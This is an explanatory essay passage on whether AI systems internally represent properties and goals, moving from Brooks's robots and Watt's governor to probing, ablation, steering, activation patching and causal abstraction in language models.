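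The "wander" layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the push from the obstacles. The result replaces the avoid layer's command to the motors. The avoid layer needs no information about wander and would still protect the robot if wander failed. The third layer, "explore", looks for a distant open place and replaces the random heading with one towards it. When obstacles force a detour, explore tracks the robot's movements and corrects the heading.

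Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected drinks cans from people's desks. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent one another no messages. For example, the arm's programs monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, which happened once the can-finding behaviour had lined the robot up with a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that someone held out to it. It navigated by rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". One set of rules applied while the fingers were apart and another while they were holding a can, and the designers chose the rules so that the second set would take Herbert back to where it started.

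Brooks reported that Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, navigated for many hours and once did the whole task in a single run. A later critic within robotics, however, knew of no record of a complete run without mistakes. Even so, Herbert shows how a sequence of actions can look planned when no part of the robot contains a plan.

### What Brooks denied

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks concluded that explicit representations and models of the world get in the way at simple levels of intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He also proposed a broader hypothesis, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulk of an intelligent system. He based this partly on evolution, which took far longer to produce perception and movement than to produce language or expert reasoning. He inferred that reasoning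 would be fairly simple to add once a creature could move around and react. His robots support the conclusion about simple levels of intelligence but are only weak evidence for the broader hypothesis, because none used language or did expert work.

Brooks also had an explanation for why people attribute goals and knowledge to such robots. Someone who watches Allen set off down a corridor, swerve around a visitor and carry on will naturally say that it wants to reach the far end and knows where the visitor is. According to Brooks, the central representation and control exist only in the observer's description. The robot is a collection of competing behaviours, and its purposes are patterns that the observer finds in the outcome. Herbert, similarly, appeared to plan paths and build maps, but it did neither.

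Critics took Brooks to mean that a robot needs no representations at all. In "Intelligence without Reason", also from 1991, he called this criticism invalid. He rejected explicit representations of goals and traditional world models, which have a separate entry for each object and track it over time. But he allowed representations that are partial models of the world, suited to a particular task. A 2020 historical review that shares its title with Brooks's "Intelligence without Representation" quotes this clarification.

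One kind of partial model describes things by their relation to the agent. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program, Pengi, that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. A traditional model would have an entry for Bee-27. Pengi instead registered "the bee that is chasing me now", which could be a different bee from one minute to the next. A researcher who searched Pengi for each bee's identity would find nothing and might conclude that Pengi did not represent bees. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed for much the same reason.

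Another robot from Brooks's laboratory makes his position on goals less clear. Maja Matarić's Toto wandered around offices and built a map of landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each landmark had its own small program, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the program for that place. The activation spread along the links, adding up distances, until it reached the program for the robot's current position, where it indicated which direction to take. Brooks presented Toto as proof that such robots can predict, plan and have goals without central or symbolic representations.

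Toto has a representation by the standards of the previous section. The links between programs correspond to the layout of the office, the spreading activation depends on those links, and Toto would get lost if they were wrong. The activated landmark also looks like a goal state, since activating a different one would send the robot to a different place. So Brooks's objection seems to be to goals written as statements for a general-purpose planner to read. His work does not show that successful robots lack internal states that represent places or determine where the robot is heading.

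### Replies by Kirsh and Etzioni

The cognitive scientist Kirsh made a related point in the same journal issue as Brooks's first paper. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), he observed that the robots are full of wires whose signals covary with edges, obstacles and movements of the hand. If covariation is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representations too, so Kirsh thought the real dispute was about concepts. An agent with the concept of red can apply it to apples and to paint, and can consider whether something it has not yet seen might be red. A creature's early vision may represent edges explicitly without the creature having a concept of an edge, because the creature cannot combine that information with anything else it knows.

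Kirsh granted that much skilled activity, such as solving a jigsaw puzzle, may not need concepts. A player does not have to work out the whole shape of every piece or think several moves ahead, because a correct placement never spoils a later one. If two pieces look equally likely, trying one in the gap will show which detail matters. The hard part is looking at the right thing at the right time. Kirsh summed up Brooks's programme as the idea that representation "can be exchanged for control". For example, a robot that has to find doors may need only a quick test for two corners in the right arrangement, as long as the doors in its building all look alike.

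This exchange works only if the surroundings contain enough clues and no choice leads to an irreversible mistake later on. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that fail this condition:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- seeing a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a recipe or taking advice
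- solving problems in advance, such as how much paper will wrap a parcel
- creative activity that no present stimulus controls, including much of language use

Ordinary tasks often combine both sorts of demand. Someone making tea for guests can pour and stir guided by sight and touch, but first has to work out how many cups to bring and whether they will all fit on the tray. Brooks thought consulting memory was usually too slow for action in the real world. Kirsh answered that speakers choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and that this must involve concepts somehow. Neither had measurements showing what share of human behaviour depends on concepts, so the figure of 97% concept-free activity, which Kirsh took as Brooks's challenge, was a guess.

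Brooks argued that researchers should build robots because the physical world does not let them simplify problems away. The computer scientist Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents, since operating systems and databases are also real environments. His group at the University of Washington was developing a "softbot", a program that received high-level goals and carried them out by issuing commands to the UNIX operating system. This work quickly led them to problems such as how to plan with incomplete information and how to revise a plan while executing it. The reply is mainly about research methods, but it also shows that the need for planning depends on the task and does not disappear just because an agent works in a real environment.

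Brooks's argument therefore applies strongly to behaviour that present stimuli can guide, and to claims about internal states that rest only on how well a system behaves. It is much weaker for the tasks on Kirsh's list. Brooks said in 1991 that nobody could yet tell whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems. Engineers who tried to extend it complained that the higher layers interfered with the lower ones, so that even a small change could force them to redesign the whole controller.

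### Watt's governor

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the dynamicist philosopher Tim van Gelder described an even simpler machine, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. He contrasted it with a computational governor, which would measure the speed and compare it with the desired one. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it and start again. Watt's governor has a spindle, turned by the engine, and two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

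The movement of the arms follows the equation

θ'' = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ'

where θ is the angle between each arm and the vertical, θ' and θ'' are the arm's angular velocity and acceleration, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction in the hinges. The first term swings the arm outwards, the second pulls it down and the third slows its movement. When the arm is at rest in a raised position, θ' and θ'' are both zero, and the equation reduces to

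cos θ = g / (l n²ω²)

For an arm half a metre long and a gear ratio of 1, this gives the following resting angles.

| Engine speed (radians per second) | Resting angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0° |
| 4.5 | 14° |
| 5 | 38° |
| 5.5 | 50° |
| 6 | 57° |

A probe trained on the arms' resting angles could read the engine's speed almost perfectly above about 4.4 radians per second, below which the arms hang straight down. Even a linear probe would do fairly well over a small range. A straight line through the values for 5 and 6 radians per second gives about 5.6 when the true speed is 5.5. Researchers would consider this an excellent result for a probe on a neural network.

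The probe's success does not even settle which property it has found. In simplified form, the engine obeys

Jω' = T(θ) − L

where J is the inertia of the flywheel, L is the load on the engine, and T(θ) is the turning force from the steam, which falls as the arms rise and close the valve. At a steady speed ω' is zero, so T(θ) = L. If the boiler pressure is constant, each resting angle then goes with exactly one load as well as one speed, and a probe for load would be as accurate as a probe for speed. We could tell them apart only by watching the governor while the speed was changing.

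### Whether the angle represents the speed

Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed, although he admitted that it is initially attractive to think it does. His definition of representation was close to Haugeland's. In his 1998 reply, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel accepted that a representation stands in for something else and argued that the arms stand in for the engine's speed.

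Van Gelder first argues that an explanation should mention representations only if they help to explain something, and that standard explanations of the governor never mention them. Bechtel thinks this shows only that those explanations don't use the word "representation". The governor has three parts that work on different principles: the steam drives the flywheel, the rotation of the spindle raises the arms, and the linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Anyone explaining the device to a beginner would start by pointing out that the angle of the arms registers the speed.

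Both philosophers agree that a correlation between angle and speed would not alone make one represent the other. Bechtel also requires that something use the angle because of the correlation, and he thinks the valve does so here.

Van Gelder then denies that there is a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine except when both are steady. Suppose the engine in our example jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second. At first the arms are still at 38°, so a probe trained on resting angles would output a speed of 5. According to the equation, the arms begin to swing outwards with an acceleration of about 5.4 radians per second squared, while the valve is already responding to an angle that does not fit the new speed. Bechtel replies that representations can be wrong or out of date. He borrows Millikan's example of a radiation alarm whose alarms represent leaks even though every one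 has been false, because there has never been a leak.

The lag is also less of an obstacle to decoding than it seems. If we rearrange the arm's equation, we get

ω² = (θ'' + (g/l) sin θ + rθ') / (n² cos θ sin θ)

so a probe that received the arm's velocity and acceleration as well as its angle could recover the speed while it was changing. But the valve responds to the angle alone. The richer probe would therefore extract information that the governor doesn't use, which is the usual danger with powerful probes.

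Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously determine each other. Each appears in the equation for the other. He held that this relationship is too subtle to call representation, which suggests a signal passing from one thing to another. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. His example is the molecule ADP. A high level of ADP indicates that a cell needs energy, and it also keeps fermentation going, which then uses up the ADP. Biochemists readily treat the ADP level as a signal.

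An experiment on the hinges would favour Bechtel. If we lock the arms at 38°, the valve will stay at the setting for 5 radians per second, whatever the engine does. We could also replace the arms with an electric speedometer and a motor that moves the linkage to the same positions. The new governor would share hardly any parts or equations with the old one, but both would regulate the engine by using a signal for speed to control the valve. Unlike van Gelder's equation for the arms, Bechtel's description captures what the two devices have in common.

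Other behaviour of the governor favours van Gelder. If the hinges have too little friction, the arms overshoot, the valve overcorrects, and the engine's speed swings up and down, a fault known as hunting. The statement that the angle stands in for the speed is equally true of a governor that hunts and one that settles, so to explain the difference we need the friction term and the way the two equations affect each other. Saying that the angle keeps misrepresenting the speed in the faulty governor only redescribes the swings.

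Whether the angle of the governor's arms counts as a representation also depends on how much we require of one. The engine's speed is always present and always drives the arms, so the angle fails Haugeland's requirement that the thing represented may be absent. Ramsey would class it as a relay, like the firing pin of a gun. It probably qualifies on a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, though it isn't obvious what it represents. The valve keeps the speed steady when its opening matches the load, so on such a theory the angle might represent the load rather than the speed. Bechtel seems right that the governor uses the angle as a signal for speed, but he calls such representations very low-level, and nothing about the governor requires us to say that it believes the engine is going too fast.

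Van Gelder wanted a theory of cognition, and the governor was only a model for it. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) sums up the theory in the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defends this as an open empirical hypothesis. The hypothesis does not imply that minds lack representations. In work that Bechtel quotes, van Gelder and Robert Port allow that a dynamical system's states, trajectories and settings may all represent things. A trajectory is a path through a series of states, so a probe that reads one state at a time could miss what the trajectory represents.

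### Evolved agents and two kinds of explanation

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, studied systems that are more like animals than the governor is but still small enough to analyze completely. Beer used an artificial form of evolution to produce simulated agents, each with a small neural network, by keeping and altering the networks that did best at a task. Nobody decided what the internal states should mean. The state y of each neuron changes according to

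τᵢ yᵢ' = −yᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

where τ is a time constant, w the strength of a connection, σ the sigmoid function, b a constant and I the input from the sensors. If a neuron receives no input of any kind, its state decays towards zero, and about 37% of it is left after a time τ. A neuron with a large τ can therefore carry a trace of something the agent is no longer sensing.

In "The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent" (2003), Beer analyzed an agent that moved from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent first centred itself under the object and then scanned it by moving back and forth, so its movements affected what it sensed, which in turn affected its next movements. When Beer swapped a circle for a diamond or a diamond for a circle during the fall, the effect depended on how late he made the swap. The decision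 developed over time through the interaction between the agent and its surroundings, and it would be misleading to pick out one moment when an internal "circle" signal switched on.

A probe might still succeed, because late in a trial an agent that is catching a circle is in a different state from one that is avoiding a diamond. A classifier trained on the agent's neurons would probably distinguish the two, but it might be detecting the movement already under way rather than a judgement about shape that caused it. The same problem arises when a researcher probes a language model's activation just before the answer, when the next word may already be nearly determined.

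Beer later moved away from treating dynamics and information as rivals. In "Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents" (2015), Beer and Paul Williams studied an agent that saw two circles fall, one after the other, and had to catch the second if it was smaller than the first and avoid it if it was larger. They used information theory to follow information about the circles' sizes through the agent until it combined into a decision. They also analyzed the same agent with dynamical systems theory, showing how its possible states and their timing produced that decision. They then proposed a way to relate the two analyses.

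Unlike the governor, the agent in this task has to take account of something that is no longer there. Its response must depend on the size of the first circle, which has gone by the time the second is falling, so some state must carry that information across the gap. The state need not be a neuron, because an agent can also keep track of something by leaving its body in a different position, much as Herbert's fingers determined which rules it followed. But the state does meet the requirement of standing in for something absent, which the governor's arms do not. The dynamical equations describe how the state does this, but they don't remove the need for it.

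The philosopher Anthony Chemero defends a version of the dynamicists' view that does not depend on whether representations exist. In "Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance" (2000), he separates the claim that cognitive systems contain no representations from the claim that we don't need to mention representations to explain them. He grants that the governor's arms can count as representations under a theory like Millikan's. But he argues that someone with the equations can already predict what the governor will do, and that calling the arms' angle a representation adds no predictions. *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) extends this approach to perception and action in animals and people.

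Chemero's argument is persuasive for the governor because two short equations make its behaviour easy to understand. It is harder to apply to a large neural network. We have a complete mathematical description of any open language model, and it predicts every output exactly, but reading through billions of weights explains very little. The same argument would make it pointless to say that a chess program represents the queen's position, since its machine code also predicts every move. A representational description is useful if it is much shorter than the full one and still predicts new cases correctly. The experiments that edited Othello-GPT's board largely meet this standard, but a probe's accuracy on ordinary examples does not.

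### Decoding speed and looking for goals

The governor shows that a property can be decoded almost perfectly from a system whose behaviour can be explained without representations, at least on Chemero's view and by the stricter standards of Haugeland and Ramsey. The governor also passes a basic test of use, since locking its arms disables the regulation. A researcher who decodes a property from a network's internal state and then finds that damaging that state changes the output has shown as much as Bechtel showed about the governor. That may justify calling the state a signal for the property, but calling it a belief requires further evidence, such as evidence that the state can guide behaviour when the property is absent or that it combines with other information in new situations.

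Watt's governor also shows that a system can appear to have a goal without representing it. An observer would say that the governor aims to keep the engine at a certain speed. In the computational governor, some part must store that speed so that the program can compare it with the actual one. Watt's governor makes no such comparison. The speed it maintains depends on the combination of arm length, gear ratio, linkage and valve, and no moving part takes a value that encodes that speed.

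Learned behaviour can be similar. Pattie Maes and Brooks programmed a six-legged robot in which each leg's behaviours learned when to become active. A switch on the robot's belly gave negative feedback. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot walked reliably with an alternating gait in which three legs support it at a time. On Shea's account, walking could be a task function of the robot because feedback had stabilized it. Yet the learning rules were local to each leg's behaviours, and the gait came from how the legs influenced one another.

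A neural network's consistent tendency towards some outcome is therefore poor evidence that one of its activations encodes that outcome. The tendency may instead be spread over the weights. If it is the same for every input, an ordinary probe also has nothing to learn, because every training example has the same label. A researcher could compare networks with different tendencies, but a probe that distinguishes their activations might be detecting some other difference between them.

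Conversely, a probe may succeed without finding a goal. Suppose we train one to predict, from the gap between Herbert's fingers, whether the robot is looking for a can or returning home. It would be very accurate, and putting a can in Herbert's hand would switch the robot from one activity to the other. The gap therefore affects what Herbert does, but it doesn't encode where home is. If someone carried Herbert to another building and gave it a can, it would keep following its rules for doors and corridors, and nothing inside it could register that they no longer led back to the start. Toto's activated landmark, by contrast, specifies a destination, and the rest of the map computes a route there from wherever the robot is.

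### Networks that carry information over many steps

The engine responds continuously to the governor's arms, but a language model receives no response from outside while it computes a single token, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Van Gelder's argument from mutual influence therefore does not apply to that computation. It may apply to a model working as an agent, whose commands change files or web pages that it later reads.

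Models also have to use information long after it first appears. Herbert could work with a three-second memory because it could sense the can, the door and the state of its own hand when it needed to. A language model may read on the first page of a document that a meeting has moved to Thursday and have to use this fact twenty pages later. Attention then gives it access to activations it computed on the first page. Some of these may carry conclusions that the text doesn't state, as in Othello-GPT.

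But much of what looks like memory in a language model may be closer to Herbert's method. The prompt stays available, so the model can sometimes look up a word again instead of relying on an earlier conclusion. A coding agent can likewise open a file each time it needs the contents, using the file itself instead of an internal model of it. To find out whether an earlier activation stands in for something, a researcher has to change that activation without changing the prompt, then see whether the later answer follows the altered activation or the text.

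## Testing whether a network uses what the probe reads

To test whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers can overwrite any number in the network's activations and then let the rest of the computation run. Making the right edit is hard, because a careless one may damage much more than the probed property or produce an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally.

### Harding's three experiments

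Harding gives an experiment for each of the three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation). A successful probe shows that the information is present, while testing the other two criteria requires editing the activation.

To test for use, the researcher makes the activation less informative about the property and leaves everything else about it alone. Let a be the edit, g any plausible probe for the property, and g′ any plausible probe for some other property. The edit must satisfy two conditions:

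H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

KL(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0

An intervention that removes a property from a network's internal representation should make every plausible probe for that property less certain (raising the entropy of its predictions) while leaving predictions about other properties almost unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the way we would expect from losing that property, the network was using the information.

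The kind of damage matters as well as the amount. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output has changed, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. The edit has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

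The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the network. In Harding's example, a network wrongly rejects a grammatical sentence, perhaps because it treats the noun "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until plausible probes classify the word as a noun, again without disturbing other properties. If the network now accepts the sentence, the activation had misrepresented the word's part of speech. If the probes already classified the word as a noun, the activation needed no correction and the error arose elsewhere. For instance, later layers may have mishandled correct information, which Baker and colleagues call "misuse".

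### Two obstacles

These experiments are ideals, and Harding identifies two obstacles to carrying them out. One is that we do not know how the later layers decode the property. We know every multiplication they perform, but not which features of an activation they use to identify a noun. An edit that defeats one probe may therefore leave intact the signal the network relies on. The definition refers to every plausible probe because each is a guess about how the later layers might decode the property. Harding suggests using only linear probes that are no larger than their accuracy requires. In practice, a researcher can train several such probes and treat them as a sample.

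The other obstacle is that one activation carries information about many properties. An edit that removes information about whether a noun is plural might also scramble information about which words depend on which, and the model would then choose the wrong verb because of that side effect. Nobody can check every other property, but training extra probes takes little compute, so Harding recommends checking many. Researchers can also compare an edit with random edits of the same size, or choose inputs where two usually correlated properties don't occur together. If no edit can change one property without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

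### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, carried out a version of the test for use on BERT. They erased a property with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe and then flattens all the activations along the probe's direction w:

new h = h − (w · h / w · w) w

The two-number truth probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a probability of 0.95. Flattening moves this activation to (0.5, 1), where w · h is 0, so the probability falls to 0.62 and the entropy of the prediction rises from 0.28 to 0.96 bits. The probe now gives every statement the same probability of 0.62. Another probe may still succeed by using a different direction, so the method is to train a new one on the flattened activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably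 better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still produced the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time because the word was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
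|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite well, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of damage, much more than removing random directions. Probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage across the six properties (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to decode even when the last layer doesn't depend on it.

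The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker than it looks. The method removed up to 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. As a control, the researchers restored the correct label for each word and retrained the part of the model that predicts words. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the finer parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency, so the dependency edit must have removed other information as well.

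The answer also depends on which activations the researcher edits. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, its original training task, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end reduced this to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% when random directions were removed. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word, and not at all when it only has to repeat one.

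Harding points out that repeated projection meets neither condition fully. It blocks only linear probes, and a non-linear probe can often still recover the property. It also erases everything along the chosen directions, including other properties that share them, although the test requires only some increase in uncertainty. Later methods are designed to do less damage. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, calculates the smallest average change that makes every linear probe useless. AlterRep pushes the activation towards one value of the property instead of erasing it, so it is closer to Harding's test for misrepresentation.

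### Steering and patching

An ablation with good controls supports the claim that the network needs the information at that point. Steering tests something different, namely whether a direction is able to change the output. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and adds their product to the activation:

new h = h + αv

If adding a "French" direction makes a model answer in French, the direction can influence the language of the answer. This does not show that the model normally uses this direction to determine which language it answers in.

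Adding αv to an activation can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use the direction v. One reason is that this also moves the activation by smaller amounts along many other directions. If u is another direction, and both u and v have length 1, the activation moves along u by α(u · v). Suppose v comes from a probe, u controls the output, and their cosine is only 0.1. With α = 20, the activation still moves 2 units along u, which may be enough to change the answer. The effect of u would then be wrongly attributed to v. A strong push can also take the activation well outside its normal range, where the later layers may behave in ways they otherwise never do. And the network may never vary its activations along v on its own.

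Neuroscientists therefore prefer to combine evidence from stimulation with evidence from damage. Baker and colleagues describe the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Electrical stimulation there, which corresponds to steering, makes people see something like a face. Injuries there impair face recognition but spare other visual abilities. This sparing corresponds to Harding's second condition.

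Activation patching uses values that the network has produced itself. To find out which component supplies the location of a landmark, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries something that matters to the answer. It is also possible to patch along a single direction v of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation as it was:

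new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ is the activation from the other run.

Patching works best with pairs of inputs that differ in just one property, and such pairs are hard to construct outside simple tasks. Harding also points out that a patch from a sentence with a noun in the right place tests the noun hypothesis only if the network represented *that* word as a noun, which is the kind of thing the experiment was supposed to establish. The patch shows what happens when the network is given the activation from another input, but that activation may not represent the word correctly.

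### A network with three numbers

A very small network shows how these methods can disagree. It has an activation of three numbers and outputs

sign(h₁ + 2h₃)

which is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The first two numbers both track a property: they are 1 when an input has it and −1 when it does not. The third is always 0. So every activation is either (1, 1, 0) or (−1, −1, 0), and a probe on h₂ is right every time, even though h₂ does not appear in the formula.

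In the following table, the original input lacks the property and has activation (−1, −1, 0) and output −1. The patches come from an input that has the property.

| Intervention | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Set h₂ to 0 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Set h₁ to 0 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 (no answer) |
| Steer by adding 1 to h₃ | (−1, −1, 1) | +1 |
| Patch h₁ | (1, −1, 0) | +1 |
| Patch h₂ | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
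| Patch h₂ and h₃ together | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Patch along (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

Steering with h₃ works perfectly even though h₃ carries no information, so successful steering reveals little about what the network normally uses. It can even seem to vindicate a probe that reads a feature the network ignores. Because h₃ is 0 on all the data, a probe can give it any weight without changing its predictions there, so a probe with weights (0, 1, 1) is exactly as accurate as one with weights (0, 1, 0). Someone who trained the first probe would find that it predicts the property without error and that steering along it flips the output. Both results would be correct even though the network makes no use of h₂.

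The last row of the table is the most misleading. The two activations differ by √2 along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, so the patch adds (0, 1, 1) to the original activation. All of that difference comes from h₂, which cannot affect the output, but the patch also adds 1 to h₃, which can affect the output but never does so in normal running. The network then behaves as if the property had changed, through a route that the patch created.

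Harding's test for use gives a sensible result here if the researcher specifies which state is supposed to be the representation. If it is the whole activation, setting h₂ to 0 is not a proper ablation, because a probe can still read the property from h₁. A proper ablation removes h₁ as well, and the network then fails, so it uses the property. If the candidate is h₂ alone, setting it to 0 is a proper ablation, and the network performs as before.

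### The patching illusion and the reply

I adapted this network from one that researchers built to expose a problem with real models.

 

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the effect an interpretability illusion and reports an example in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" with the right name, in this case Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

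Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They searched for the position signal in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction eliminates the preference, and a larger reduction means the model favours the wrong name on average.

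| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, keeping only the part that later weights can use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, keeping only the part that later weights can use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

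Patching the whole MLP did nothing useful, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Likewise, in the three-number network, patching h₂ and h₃ together has no effect, while patching along a diagonal between them flips the output. An MLP has plenty of room for such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions cannot affect anything later. In the residual stream, by contrast, the patch worked almost as well without the part that cannot affect anything later.

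In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object that even a plainly faithful direction can fail the test of discarding the unusable part. In the three-number network, for example, only the part of an activation that lies along (1, 0, 2) affects the output, and for the h₁ direction that part is (0.2, 0, 0.4). A patch that uses just this part moves the sum h₁ + 2h₃ from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the effect of patching h₁ itself. The test would therefore class h₁, the number the network really relies on, as an illusion. The diagonal direction would keep two-fifths of its effect and so look better than h₁.

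This calculation leaves the remaining part at its shortened length. If we stretch it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, the patch recovers its full effect for both h₁ and the diagonal direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network this small, with or without this rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their own toy network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden numbers can turn the illusory direction into the faithful one. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components.

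Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patches in MLP layers flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own work on another model had achieved about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much a patch shifts the model's preference between answers, because models often combine several components, and three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. Neither group treats the MLP direction as a good account of how GPT-2 keeps track of the names. The most persuasive evidence against it is the failure of patching the whole component and Wang and colleagues' independent account of where the signal travels.

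The illusion can also arise when researchers edit facts in a model. Peter Hase and colleagues found that a small change to a layer's weights can replace a fact whether or not the model seems to store the fact in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Changing a model's output about the Eiffel Tower is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

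### When removing a feature changes nothing

Negative results can also mislead. Suppose another network outputs the sign of h₁, but uses h₂ instead whenever h₁ is 0. Setting h₁ to 0 doesn't change the output because the network then uses h₂, and setting h₂ to 0 doesn't either because the network is still using h₁. A researcher who tried each separately might conclude that neither matters, although h₁ normally determines every answer. The researcher would have to remove both to see that the network depends on the property.

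Large language models contain backups of this kind. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled a component, later components that are normally inactive could partly make up for the loss. An edit can also fail because it missed a second copy of the information, or because later layers decode the property in a way that none of the researcher's probes matched. Any of these could explain Ghosh's finding that removing truth directions barely weakened the effect of a role. A simpler possible explanation is that the model did not use those directions.

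Harding suggests looking at what happens immediately after the edit as well as at the final output. Researchers can use the model's output weights to convert the activation at each later layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. If the prediction changes just after the edit and then recovers, a later part of the network has compensated. If it never changes, that is stronger evidence that the network was not using the information, though it may still be using another copy elsewhere.

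### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is more ambitious than testing one property at a time, because it also tests how the properties fit together. The researcher writes down a whole algorithm and checks whether the network behaves like it under interventions. For example, one algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the units, notes whether there is a 1 to carry, and then adds the tens. There is a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so if we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but take the carry from 18 + 11, it outputs 81 instead of 91. A network that implements this algorithm should have some internal state that we can copy from its run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 to make it output 81 too.

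To find that state, researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses the activation as a new list of numbers. They apply φ to the activations from both runs. In one run's list, they replace the numbers that supposedly encode the carry with those from the other run, then use the inverse of φ to turn the edited list back into an activation. If φ is a rotation and they replace only one number, this is the same as patching along a direction. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

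Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a high score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm if φ can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always lead to different activations, that each layer has some activation leading to every possible output, that the network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network gives the right answers. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved the second assumption for trained language models.

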